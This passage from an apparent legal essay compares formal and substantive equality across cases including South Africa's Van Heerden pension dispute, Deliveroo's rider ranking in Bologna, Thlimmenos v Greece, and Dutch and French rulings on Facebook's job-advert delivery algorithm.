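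She seems right, since a fifth of the beneficiaries is more than the "tiny minority" the majority described. Her reason for insisting on a close fit was also sound. Under section 9(2) a court concentrates on the people a measure helps, so a government should not be able to rely on that section to favour a loosely drawn group and avoid closer attention to the people who lose.

Mokgoro still upheld the scheme, under the ordinary ban on unfair discrimination. Van Heerden's group was not vulnerable, the scheme had a legitimate purpose, and the only loss was financial. Ngcobo also relied on this ban, noting that the rules did not mention race or politics and could discriminate only indirectly. Justice Albie Sachs agreed with all three. He wanted courts to read the two provisions together, so that a measure that fits section 9(2) closely is harder to challenge but is always subject to some test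 of proportionality.

A defender of formal equality could also use Ngcobo's reasoning. The scheme distinguished people with one parliamentary pension from people with two, much as a means test would. If likeness is judged by existing pension rights, Van Heerden and a newcomer were not alike, and treating them differently was consistent with Aristotle's formula.

But by that standard the scheme was badly drawn. Between 13 and 17 old members had served too briefly to earn a good pension from the Closed Pension Fund, and most had received only a lump sum. The lawyers called them *jammergevalle*, Afrikaans for "unfortunate ones". They were like the newcomers in the respect that mattered, yet they received the 10 per cent rate. The majority treated them as hard cases, too few to invalidate the scheme.

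### Three theories of asymmetric protection

South African law is asymmetric because a measure that helps a disadvantaged group faces a different test from one that harms it. Members of advantaged groups can still claim unfair discrimination. Sachs wrote that a "cash bonus for having backed the winning side" would have raised serious questions.

Owen Fiss, an American constitutional scholar, proposed a theory of this kind in 1976. He thought courts interpreting the equal protection clause should ask whether a law worsens or perpetuates the subordinate position of an especially disadvantaged group. Under the usual approach, courts ask whether a classification fits the law's purpose, and a law can pass that test even if it keeps such a group down. Van Heerden has no case under Fiss's principle, because politicians with two state pensions are not a subordinate group.

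In a later Boston Review exchange about immigrants' rights, one respondent thought Fiss's principle was probably the better reading of the clause, though it had been only a minor theme in the Supreme Court's decisions. Another contributor objected that Fiss first had to explain why immigrants were entitled to equal treatment at all. We can't tell whether a policy turns people into outcasts unless we know whom they should have been equal to.

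The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon rejects the comparison of likes more completely. MacKinnon (2020) argues that the opposite of equality is hierarchy, not difference, and that the Aristotelian approach hides this. Her earlier essay *Difference and Dominance* argues that women are measured against men whether they claim to be the same as men or different from them. Stella Bliss faced this problem when judges compared her with workers who had not just given birth.

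Sandra Fredman, a law professor at Oxford, argues in *Substantive equality revisited* (2016) that substantive equality needs a broader test and should not be reduced to a single formula such as dignity. Her framework has four dimensions: redressing disadvantage, countering stigma and stereotypes, giving underrepresented people a voice, and accommodating difference through structural change (University of Oxford, *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law*).

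MacKinnon replied in 2016 that this list lacked the central element, hierarchy, which in her view explains why its four elements belong together. Without it, a court could find some stigma or disadvantage in almost anybody's complaint. Van Heerden, for instance, could describe his smaller contribution as a disadvantage. Fredman's list is still useful because it can reveal what a remedy leaves undone.

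### The pension scheme on Fredman's four dimensions

The scheme reduced a financial gap that apartheid had created, but it moved money among people with good salaries. A separate programme for people who had made sacrifices in the struggle for democracy paid R14,400 a year to those aged 45 to 64 with seven years of qualifying service, less than a fourteenth of what an ordinary member of parliament earned.

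**Stigma.** A pension contribution does little to change what people think of black politicians. The scheme at least avoided adding to stigma, because it did not sort newcomers by race or past politics. Sachs thought sorting them that way would have been divisive. The judges also found nothing in the scheme that demeaned the old members. Including the 53 white newcomers helped to avoid stigma, but it also made Mokgoro doubt that the scheme fell under section 9(2).

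**Participation.** A decent pension makes a political career more feasible for someone who enters parliament late and without savings. But parliament approved these rates in 1998, so they cannot have affected who stood for election in 1994. The right to vote had already given black South Africans a voice in parliament. The old members also had a say in the decision, and the Freedom Front was the only party to dissent when the National Assembly adopted the plan.

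The scheme did least to bring about structural change. It left the Closed Pension Fund intact, as the negotiators had agreed, and compensated newcomers for being outside it. Permanent pension rules that took account of late entry into politics would have changed more, but from 1999 the employer's rate was the same at every age.

The scheme did some good on the first dimension but little on the others. Fredman's framework has no method for weighing these results, and a court that required progress on all four dimensions might reject many modest but useful measures. MacKinnon's focus on hierarchy leads to an answer more quickly, because the scheme narrowed a gap between a formerly dominant group and people it had excluded. But her approach gives no way to tell whether ten per cent was a better rate for the old members than twelve or fifteen.

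### Symmetric law in Germany and Ohio

In the European Court of Justice case *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann wanted the same promotion in Bremen's parks department. A conciliation board found them equally qualified. Bremen law then gave priority to Glissmann because women held fewer than half the posts at that level.

The judges held that this automatic priority discriminated by sex. An EU directive allowed measures to promote equal opportunity, but the court treated that permission as an exception to an individual right and read it strictly. It objected that Bremen was aiming directly at equal representation, which should instead result from equal opportunity.

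Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the European Court of Justice accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers. Unlike the earlier rule, this one had a saving clause that allowed a man to be promoted if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for women. The court also acknowledged that an equally qualified man and woman may not have equal chances, because employers may expect a woman to interrupt her career or be less flexible about her hours.

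France and the United Kingdom had objected, largely correctly, that the clause would apply only in exceptional cases, leaving the ordinary male candidate no better off than Kalanke. The court narrowed the clause further by requiring that the reasons for preferring a man not discriminate against women. The state had said that traditional criteria such as seniority and being the family's sole breadwinner put women at a disadvantage, so it could not safely rely on them to prefer a man. The clause does guarantee that somebody considers each man's case, which matters to those who value formal equality for its attention to individuals.

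The two judgments are easier to understand if we imagine 20 promotions, each with a man and a woman who are equally qualified. An employer with the prejudices described in *Marschall* might choose the man 14 times. Under Bremen's rule, the woman would get all 20 promotions. Drawing lots would give each sex about ten and would treat tied candidates alike. A formalist should prefer the lottery to both, though it would not correct bias in deciding who counts as equally qualified or the existing shortage of women in senior posts.

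American employment law is symmetric in a different way. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued Ohio's youth services department, alleging that it had denied her a management job and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. According to Proskauer's *Ames v. Ohio Dep’t of Youth Servs*, the lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Five federal appeals courts required that showing until the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2025. Ames had not yet proved discrimination, and the justices sent her case back to the lower courts, according to SCOTUSblog.

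One argument for the old rule was statistical. Suppose that 10 per cent of minority plaintiffs and 2 per cent of majority plaintiffs have suffered discrimination, and that a certain kind of evidence turns up in 60 per cent of genuine cases and 10 per cent of the rest. A minority plaintiff with that evidence has a 40 per cent chance of having suffered discrimination, while a majority plaintiff has only an 11 per cent chance. If the 10 and 2 per cent figures are accurate, the same evidence proves less for the majority plaintiff.

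But a court applying the rule then judges Ames by a generalisation about people like her, which is what the House of Lords condemned in the Prague Airport case. The Federalist Society's *In Ames v. Ohio Youth Services, the Supreme Court Follows the Text* welcomes the decision as faithful to the statute's text.

*Ames* is consistent with *Van Heerden*, because Ohio was not defending a remedial programme. South African law would not have required extra proof from the plaintiff either. The two systems differ when a government deliberately favours a disadvantaged group. American courts apply strict scrutiny to racial preferences, as in the university admissions case *Students for Fair Admissions*, and Moseneke warned his colleagues against importing that approach.

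### Who gains, who pays and when it stops

Critics of asymmetric protection often object that the better-off members of a disadvantaged group gain most from it. The pension scheme is an obvious example because it helped people who had already won seats in parliament. One reply is that exclusion from office was a wrong in itself, even to those who later did well. Mokgoro also pointed out that apartheid treated people according to their racial category, so a remedy need not require every beneficiary to prove a personal loss. These replies justify including prosperous members, but not helping only them. A government can reduce the problem by using need to decide who benefits, as this scheme partly did by considering age and existing pensions.

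Asymmetry may also force courts to rank groups by how much they have suffered. Of the 146 old members who received the lower rate, 105 were white, 28 coloured, 11 Indian and 2 black. More than a quarter came from groups that apartheid had also oppressed, although it had given most of these members a limited place in parliament. Moseneke did not discuss these members separately when he wrote that Van Heerden's class had suffered no unfair exclusion. Sachs left open what should happen when a measure helps one disadvantaged group at another's expense.

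The usual answer is that judges can compare people's positions in the matter at hand, as they could compare pensions here, without drawing up a general ranking. The Canadian test likewise requires judges to decide who is at a disadvantage. Such comparisons work when the disadvantage is easy to measure, but two groups competing for the same jobs may have suffered in ways that cannot be measured on a common scale. Symmetric law has the advantage of avoiding this difficulty, because it protects everyone against distinctions based on race or sex.

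A third worry is that remedial measures have no natural end. Disadvantages from apartheid may last for generations, and beneficiaries will usually have a reason to ask for more time. Defenders reply that a legislature can set an end date, as parliament did here, or a target. But a date may arrive before the disadvantage has gone, and a target has to specify a result, which courts may object to. Bremen's preference for women would have stopped once they held half the posts at a given level, but the EU judges counted its pursuit of equal representation against it. If courts dislike both permanent preferences and numerical targets, governments can use little except end dates.

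Remedial measures also burden individuals. Kalanke stood to lose a promotion although nobody had accused him of discriminating against women. Van Heerden's entitlement was R95,000 smaller than that of a younger newcomer on the same salary. Sachs wrote that the old members "lost nothing", but that is too generous to the scheme, since the majority accepted that Van Heerden would receive less from the new fund.

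The judges' main reply was that undoing an unjust advantage necessarily disadvantages the people who have it, and that the third question in the test rules out excessive harm. This is persuasive in Van Heerden's case, because he kept a pension that came from the same exclusion. It does not work for the *jammergevalle*, who bore the cost but had received little of the benefit. At the salary in Van Heerden's example, paying the 17 per cent rate for 15 of them over the full five years would have cost about R1.1 million before interest. In 2003 the government announced plans to set aside R400 million for additional benefits for national and provincial legislators. A court can reject the High Court's demand for strict necessity and still ask why the state did not make such a cheap correction.

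## Deliveroo's rider ranking in Bologna: treating different absences the same

The *jammergevalle* lost out because South Africa's pension rules put them in the same category as colleagues with generous pensions. Couriers for the meal delivery company Deliveroo had a similar complaint in Italy. Until November 2020, Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by how often they missed shifts they had booked. It ignored the reason for an absence, with two narrow exceptions, so a rider on strike lost as much standing as one who had overslept.

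### How riders booked their shifts

The Tribunale di Bologna (2021), the city's court of first instance, described the system in an order dated 31 December 2020. Every Monday Deliveroo opened a calendar of the following week's sessions. The 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25 per cent from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. The later groups chose from the sessions that were left.

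Two scores, based on a rider's last 14 days of work, determined her group:

- *Reliability* fell if she booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. She could log in only from inside the delivery zone, because the app checked her location.
- *Participation* measured how often she was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, when demand was highest.

Antonio Prisco, a rider who gave evidence for the unions, estimated that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. Riders could also log in without a booking if a session still had room, but Prisco said he had never managed to do so.

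The unions said that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice lowered a rider's statistics. Deliveroo denied this, although it warned riders on its own website that this could happen. Prisco testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo's only witness conceded that a late cancellation could occasionally hurt a rider's participation score, and the judge, Chiara Zompì, found that it could have at least this effect.

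Commentators often call the ranking algorithm "Frank", as Purificato (2021) does in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*. Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program for assigning orders.

### The order against Deliveroo

Three Bologna unions belonging to the CGIL, a national confederation, sued in December 2019 without naming any rider who had lost work. Italian law allows unions to claim collective discrimination when nobody can readily identify the victims.

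The relevant statute protects religion, belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but does not mention strikes. Zompì followed a 2020 ruling by Italy's highest civil court that "belief" covers union membership and activity. Some Italian lawyers objected that striking is not a belief. Purificato answers that a strike is one of the main ways workers exercise their freedom to organise. That seems right, since the freedom to join a union is worth little if a company may cut the hours of members who strike.

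Deliveroo argued that strikers could protect their scores by logging in and refusing every order, or by cancelling beforehand. Zompì rejected both suggestions. The first would require strikers to turn up at work, and the second would give Deliveroo time to replace them.

The company also said that it did not know, and did not want to know, why riders missed sessions. Zompì saw this as the source of the discrimination. Someone who stays away for a trivial reason is in a different situation from someone who is striking, ill or looking after a sick child. By ignoring the reason, Deliveroo treated these situations the same, which she considered typical of indirect discrimination.

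Deliveroo's witness gave the most damaging evidence. He explained that staff used a program that simulated attendance to correct a rider's statistics if an accident had kept her from working consecutive shifts or if the site had crashed. Deliveroo could therefore take the reasons for an absence into account, but had chosen to do so in only these two cases. A union official also testified that riders hesitated to strike because they feared losing future work.

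Nobody outside the company knew exactly how it calculated the scores. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento* (2026), a manual from the national union behind one of the claimants, reports that Prisco spent months recording waiting times, scores and penalties in a notebook. In Italian discrimination cases, claimants need only establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it. Deliveroo never explained its calculations, and this counted against it. Fernández Sánchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, traces this approach to *Danfoss*, a 1989 European case about an opaque pay system.

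Deliveroo could still have justified the ranking, but it mainly argued that its riders were self-employed. Zompì objected that riders with a legally protected reason for missing a session had no way to have the absence excused. She did not object to rewarding riders who cancelled early.

Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020 and asked the judge to close the case. She refused because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration that the system was discriminatory, and Deliveroo still denied that it was. She could not order the company to stop, but she made it publish the decision and pay the unions €50,000, partly as a deterrent.

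The employment lawyer Gabriele Fava stresses that the court condemned the system for *potentially* penalising riders. No statistics showed how many strikers had lost shifts. Fernández Sánchez replies that European law does not require an identifiable victim, partly because a rule can deter people from acting. That is a good reply here because the scoring rule itself shows that a striker who had booked a shift would lose reliability, though it does not show how much work strikers actually lost.

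According to NIdiL CGIL, Bologna's appeal court upheld the 2020 order on 14 December 2023. But WageIndicator's *Deliveroo convicted of anti-union behaviour* (2023) says that month's appeal ruling concerned a different dispute, in which Deliveroo had forced riders to accept another union's collective agreement. The manual gives the appeal a 2023 case number and lists a January 2023 ruling on that agreement, so WageIndicator is probably right. It is unclear whether any court has reviewed the 2020 order.

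### Two riders with the same score

Suppose reliability is the share of booked sessions a rider attends, and the first group requires 97 per cent. Sara and Luca each book 20 sessions and miss one, at noon on a Saturday. Sara misses hers because she is on strike, and Luca misses his because he overslept.

| | Sara (on strike) | Luca (overslept) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability if every absence counts | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
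| Can book from | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| Reliability if strikes do not count | 19 of 19 (100%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Can book from | 11:00 | 15:00 |

Prisco's estimates suggest that Sara and Luca could each lose more than 20 hours of bookings in a week by falling from the first group to the second. Sara can't complain that likes were treated differently, because Luca missed the same session and got the same score. Her complaint is that she and Luca were not alike, which falls under the other half of Aristotle's formula, that unlike cases should be treated differently.

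The striking rider's case doesn't depend on a proxy either. Eastleigh's pension age put men at a disadvantage because it tracked sex. Deliveroo wanted to measure attendance itself, and it may have counted absences without error. Suppose riders missed 1,000 sessions in a year, only 20 of them because of strikes. We could then infer almost nothing from a missed session about whether the rider had been on strike. An auditor looking for a correlation between low scores and union activity might find none, even though each striker would still lose her place in the queue.

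Some Italian scholars think the discrimination was direct. Carinci classifies it that way in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*. Marzia Barbera, whose view Fernández Sánchez reports, compares it with the Bulgarian electricity meters case because Deliveroo consciously decided which absences to excuse. Maria Vittoria Ballestrero disagrees because nobody proved that the company had designed the ranking to punish strikers. The unions did allege that Deliveroo introduced the ranking when riders began striking in 2017 and 2018, but Zompì did not rely on that.

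Sara can also use the two exceptions to argue that Deliveroo broke the first half of the formula, which requires treating likes alike. She and an injured rider both have a reason that the law protects, but Deliveroo excused only the injured rider.

### A conviction that had nothing to do with accountancy

The European Court of Human Rights had recognised a duty to treat different cases differently twenty years earlier, in *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000). In 1983, a court martial convicted Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, of insubordination for refusing on religious grounds to wear a Greek military uniform. He later passed the examination to become a chartered accountant, but the board responsible refused to appoint him because he had a conviction for a serious crime.

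The board's rule did not mention religion and would also have excluded someone convicted of fraud. Until then, the court had found discrimination when states treated people in similar situations differently without an objective and reasonable justification. It now held that states also discriminate when they "fail to treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different" without such a justification, as quoted in Minority Rights Group's *Thlimmenos v Greece* (2000).

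Greece could still keep criminals out of accountancy in general, but it was wrong to make no exception for people like Thlimmenos. The Council of Europe's *Thlimmenos v. Greece* explains that his conviction did not imply any dishonesty that would affect his work. The judges also thought it disproportionate to punish him further, since he had already been to prison.

The duty applies only when the difference is significant, and even then a state may have a good reason to apply one rule to everybody. A Jehovah's Witness convicted of fraud would have had a much weaker case.

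Zompì did not cite *Thlimmenos*, though her reasoning is similar. But Sara's position is harder to defend than Thlimmenos's by Aristotle's test of relevance. Refusing to wear a uniform has no bearing on a person's bookkeeping, whereas knowing who went on strike may well help Deliveroo predict who will miss shifts. The law forbids the company to act on this information even though it might be useful, as it forbids car insurers to act on a customer's sex.

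### Is this still formal equality?

A defender of formal equality can plausibly accept both decisions. Each court wanted an organisation to look more closely at an individual's reasons, and Luca keeps his lower score. Neither court demanded equal results for different groups or tried to make up for past disadvantage. But the Greek board could say it had already satisfied formal equality by applying one rule to everyone, and so could Deliveroo, apart from its two exceptions.

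Someone also has to decide which differences count. A third rider, Paolo, might miss the same session because a thief has taken his bicycle. He is less responsible for his absence than Sara, who chose to stay away. But Zompì's reasoning protects her and not him, because the Italian constitution guarantees the right to strike and no comparable law protects riders whose bicycles are stolen. Westen would say that the right to strike decides the case and that equality adds nothing.

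Equality law helped in practice because its ban on discrimination applied whether or not riders were employees. Italy also has a special procedure against anti-union conduct, but Purificato reports that in February 2021 a judge in Florence refused to let unions use it against Deliveroo because of the riders' employment status. Unions later won cases under that procedure too.

The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) went further than the Bologna order in a November ruling on the "excellence score" that Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, gave its couriers. The score rose with the number of deliveries a courier had made in the previous 28 days and with work around dinner time at weekends and on holidays. Couriers with higher scores could book sessions earlier. The judge held that Foodinho discriminated indirectly by making couriers compete while ignoring age, disability and family circumstances. He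 also found that the weekend criterion disadvantaged Jews who observe the Sabbath. According to NIdiL CGIL, he also condemned the penalty for missed sessions because it affected strikers, and awarded the unions €40,000.

Deliveroo could have corrected Sara's score by leaving one session out of the count. Foodinho has no such simple correction for a courier who makes 60 deliveries in 28 days because she looks after her father, while a colleague makes 120. It would have to guess how many she could otherwise have made, or stop rewarding volume. Her case is much closer to substantive equality, because it concerns a disadvantage she already has. Foodinho's weak defence also contributed a good deal to the ruling. The company insisted that the scores were for the couriers' own benefit and did not explain why its business needed them. A company that made a proper case for rewarding productivity might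 win.

### What the company would have to know

To distinguish Sara from Luca, Deliveroo would normally need to ask why each of them was absent. An employer could use a list of strikers to retaliate against them. Excusing illness may require medical evidence, and a courier who wants an exemption for the Sabbath has to disclose her religion. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about health, religion and union membership, and requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need.

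Because Deliveroo did not ask why riders were absent, its managers did not have to decide whose excuse to believe, an advantage that Zompì did not discuss. The two exceptions she pointed to show that the company could correct scores, but it already knew when its own site had crashed, and it would not have known when a rider's child was ill.

Data protection law limits how platforms score couriers as well as what they may know about them. According to NIdiL CGIL, Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 over a scoring system that penalised couriers for illness and strikes, among other failings. In 2024 it fined the company another €5 million, partly for tracking couriers continuously and for unlawful facial recognition.

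How much privacy riders lose depends on the reason for the absence. Strikes are usually public, so Deliveroo could ignore every absence in the affected area during a strike without recording who took part. Luca would also escape a penalty if he overslept that day, but that seems a minor drawback. Illness is harder to excuse without asking for reasons. The company could allow every rider two unexplained absences in 14 days, which would spare many people from giving reasons, but a rider with a chronic illness who missed five sessions would still have to reveal it or accept a lower score. Dropping the ranking, as Deliveroo did, avoids these questions, but the company can't then use early booking to reward riders who turn up.

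## Facebook job adverts in the Netherlands and France: a proxy the system learned

Deliveroo's managers chose to score attendance, so anyone who found out about the rule could argue against it. Facebook's system for delivering job adverts learns its rules from users' past behaviour, so it can follow rules that nobody at the company chose. When campaigners tested the system, men and women saw adverts for very different jobs. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France concluded that Facebook's owner, Meta, was discriminating indirectly by sex.

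### Global Witness's test

Global Witness, a British campaign group, paid Facebook to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The test covered the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa, and the results came in after about a week. The data on who saw each advert came from Ad Manager, Facebook's own tool for advertisers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

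Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that Meta barred employers in the Netherlands, France and many other European countries from targeting job adverts by sex. The differences therefore arose in delivery, when Facebook's software selects which users will see an advert.

| Job advertised | Where | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | All six countries | 90.9% men |
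| Preschool teacher | All six countries | 78.6% women |
| Mechanic | Netherlands | 96% men |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Early-childhood post | France | 94% women |
| Pilot | France | 85% men |

Ekklesia published the six-country figures and those for Dutch receptionists and chefs. The Dutch mechanic figure comes from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. The French figures come from the annual report of the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body (*Rapport annuel d'activité 2025*, 2026).

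These percentages depend partly on who uses Facebook. If women made up 60 per cent of Dutch users, a neutral system would show each advert to an audience about 60 per cent female. But no single share of women among users can explain why almost everyone who saw the receptionist advert was a woman and almost everyone who saw the mechanic advert was a man. If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a woman was about 32 times as likely as a man to see the receptionist advert.

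### How a prediction about clicks becomes a prediction about sex

A Facebook spokesperson, responding to an earlier British complaint by Global Witness, said the system tries to show people adverts "they will be most interested in". It uses their behaviour on and off the platform to do this. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* notes that the system learns from what users click, so it can build up a biased picture of a user.

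A simplified auction shows how small differences can grow. A garage offers one euro for every click on its advert for a mechanic. The software estimates that a typical man has a 2.2 per cent chance of clicking and a typical woman a 1.8 per cent chance, so showing him the advert is worth 2.2 cents and showing it to her is worth 1.8. If a rival advertiser will pay 2 cents to reach either of them, only the man sees the garage's advert. Across many typical users, a difference of less than half a percentage point produces an entirely male audience. The software then collects new clicks only from men, so it gets no data to correct its estimate for women if that was too low. Real users and prices vary more, which makes the split less absolute.

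Prices alone can also skew an audience. Lambrecht and Tucker (*Algorithmic Bias?*, 2018) studied a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it because competition among advertisers makes younger women more expensive to reach, so software that minimises costs shows the advert to fewer of them. Price is unlikely to be the main explanation for Global Witness's results, because women would have to be expensive to reach with an advert for mechanics but cheap to reach with one for receptionists.

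### Why deleting the sex field fails

After civil rights groups sued in the United States, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. It later extended the change to Canada and the EU. Global Witness's test suggests this was not enough, because the software that delivers adverts could still divide their audience by sex. The obvious next step would be to delete users' sex from the data this software uses.

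Suppose Facebook does this for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 60 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women follow pages about cars. The software finds that people who follow these pages often click on adverts for mechanics, so it shows the garage's advert to all of them and nobody else. The advert reaches 600 men and 100 women, an audience that is 86 per cent male.

The rule is consistent. Everyone who followed car pages saw the advert, and people who followed none did not, whether they were men or women. It also satisfies *individual fairness*, the machine-learning requirement that similar people receive similar outputs, if the designers measure similarity by the pages people follow.

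Deleting the car pages as well would help only if nothing else carried the same information. Suppose football pages attract the same shares of men and women, and that within each sex the two interests are unrelated:

| Pages followed | Men | Women | Makeup of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and football | 360 | 10 | 97% men |
| Only one of the two | 480 | 180 | 73% men |
| Neither | 160 | 810 | 84% women |

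Each interest alone is a fairly weak proxy for sex, but following both is a strong one. With hundreds of such details, software can nearly reconstruct the deleted field, and it will do so whenever that helps predict clicks.

The people who lose most are women who would have wanted the job. Suppose 100 of the men and 40 of the women would apply if they saw the advert, and 90 of those men and 20 of those women follow car pages. The advert misses a tenth of the interested men and half of the interested women. If interest in the work is what makes people alike, the rule treats many like people differently. Bannor makes the related point in the interview that a user's profile does not show who is suited to a job or qualified for it.

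Deleting the field would also make the problem harder to fix, because Facebook would no longer know that 86 per cent of the garage's audience was male and could not easily find more women to show the advert to.

### The Dutch opinion

Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness took their evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under Dutch equality law. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In Opinion 2025-17, issued on 18 February 2025, the institute found that displaying job adverts on Facebook is a service under that law, and that Meta Ireland, as its provider, must therefore not discriminate by sex.

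The burden of proof decided much of the case. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the institute accepted that Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta Ireland then had to rebut. The company acknowledged that a user's sex can be part of the algorithm and did not refute the suggestion that this could promote stereotyping. Global Witness had also found that some age groups saw certain adverts more often than other groups did, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

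Shifting the burden of proof was reasonable, because a woman who never sees an advert doesn't know that she missed it. The candidates who failed the Home Office's promotion exam at least knew that they had failed. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, examines job applicants' inability to meet the burden of proof as one of two main obstacles to claims of direct discrimination by recruitment software. Global Witness obtained evidence by placing adverts itself. Meta could fairly object that a short test with a few adverts is weak evidence about a system that delivers a great many, but only Meta had data on the rest.

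Besides finding a disparity, the institute held that Meta Ireland has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm produces stereotyping and to take measures to neutralise it, and that the company had not shown that it did so. This duty goes beyond formal equality, because Meta could not meet it just by applying the same rule to every user. It would have to look at the sex of the people who see each advert.

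The opinion is not legally binding, but a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer whom Dotto interviewed, thought it could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to modify algorithms.

### The French decision

The Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The Défenseur cited the audience figures and earlier studies of algorithmic discrimination, and found that the evidence raised a presumption of indirect discrimination based on sex.

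It identified a disadvantage for each sex. Men are less likely to see adverts for jobs that women mostly do, and women are less likely to see adverts for jobs that men mostly do, which is a greater disadvantage for women if those jobs are better paid. Showing every man and every woman ten job adverts a week would not by itself solve this problem, because a man's lost chance of a nursery job does not make up for a woman's lost chance of becoming a pilot.

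The Défenseur recommended that Meta take whatever measures were needed to make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave it three months. Meta responded that November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*), saying that it disagreed with the decision and was "assessing our options" (quoted in HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

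This decision is not binding either. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can formally call on it to act by a deadline and then publish a special report that names it. Publicity is a modest threat to a company that has already faced several discrimination lawsuits. The Défenseur's April 2026 annual report summarises the case as an example of how statistics can prove discrimination, but does not name Meta. Bannor still regarded the Dutch opinion as a precedent in October 2026, because it was the first in which an equality body confirmed that a big technology company owes a duty of care.

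### Why indirect discrimination?

HCAMag's translation of the French decision says that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". That is close to a definition of direct discrimination, yet the same sentence calls the discrimination indirect. The classification by the Dutch institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, is puzzling too. Its own guide for employers, *Recruiter of computer?*, explains that an algorithm discriminates directly when it selects on a protected characteristic such as sex, and Meta had acknowledged that sex can be one of the inputs.

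This is partly because the complainants had asked the Dutch institute about indirect discrimination. Their evidence also suited that claim, since audience figures show a disparity but not its cause. Nobody outside Meta knew how much weight the software gave to sex compared with a user's age, location and interests.

The Dutch institute had already considered a case about an algorithm in 2023, when the makers of the dating app Breeze feared that their matching algorithm showed the profiles of non-white users less often. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) reports that the institute accepted the company's assumptions, ruled out direct discrimination and, as in the Facebook case, found indirect discrimination.

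*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm explicitly used applicants' nationality. The Dutch data protection authority still analysed this as indirect discrimination, because nationality alone does not determine whether someone is eligible for the benefit. That reasoning is unconvincing, since an employer who takes five marks off every woman's exam paper discriminates directly, even if most women still pass and the marks are only one factor in the decision.

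### The case for calling it direct

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns, Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and Hilde Weerts argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that some proxies in algorithms amount to direct discrimination. They propose two tests. The first is *proxy capacity*, which a feature or combination of features has if it is linked closely enough to a protected characteristic to stand in for it. The second is *proxy use*, which means that the algorithm relies on that link to reach its output. A pension age that differs by sex, as at Eastleigh's swimming pool, would pass both tests. A close proxy that a company stores but its software doesn't use would pass only the first.

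An experimental recruitment tool built by Amazon marked down applications that mentioned a women's chess team or attendance at a women's college. Amazon said it never used the tool. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* suggests that a court could treat such criteria as indirect discrimination, or as direct discrimination if they are "inextricably linked" with sex, as the EU's Court of Justice found pregnancy to be in *Dekker*. Direct discrimination seems the better classification for the women's college criterion, since a man could hardly have attended one.

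Facebook's delivery system is a harder case. Under a strict test, following car pages is not a proxy for being a man, because 100 women follow them and 400 men do not. Adding football pages makes the match much closer, but liking cars and football is not inextricably linked to being a man in the way pregnancy is to being a woman. Oddly, then, a profile that identifies men with 97 per cent accuracy may support only a claim of indirect discrimination.

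A more promising argument would rely on Meta's acknowledgement about the sex field. Meta could change only the recorded sex in a woman's profile and run the delivery software again. If she would now see the mechanic's advert, her sex made the difference and the discrimination looks direct. But a negative result would prove little, because changing one field may barely affect the prediction when hundreds of other details already indicate that she is probably a woman.

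A defender of formal equality can reply that Facebook responds to what each user does, and that any woman who follows car pages can see the garage's advert. This is a fair point if the system relies only on her behaviour. But the software predicts her clicks from what people with similar profiles have clicked. If it also uses her sex, it acts on a generalisation about women, much as the immigration officers at Prague Airport acted on one about Roma.

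### What turns on the label

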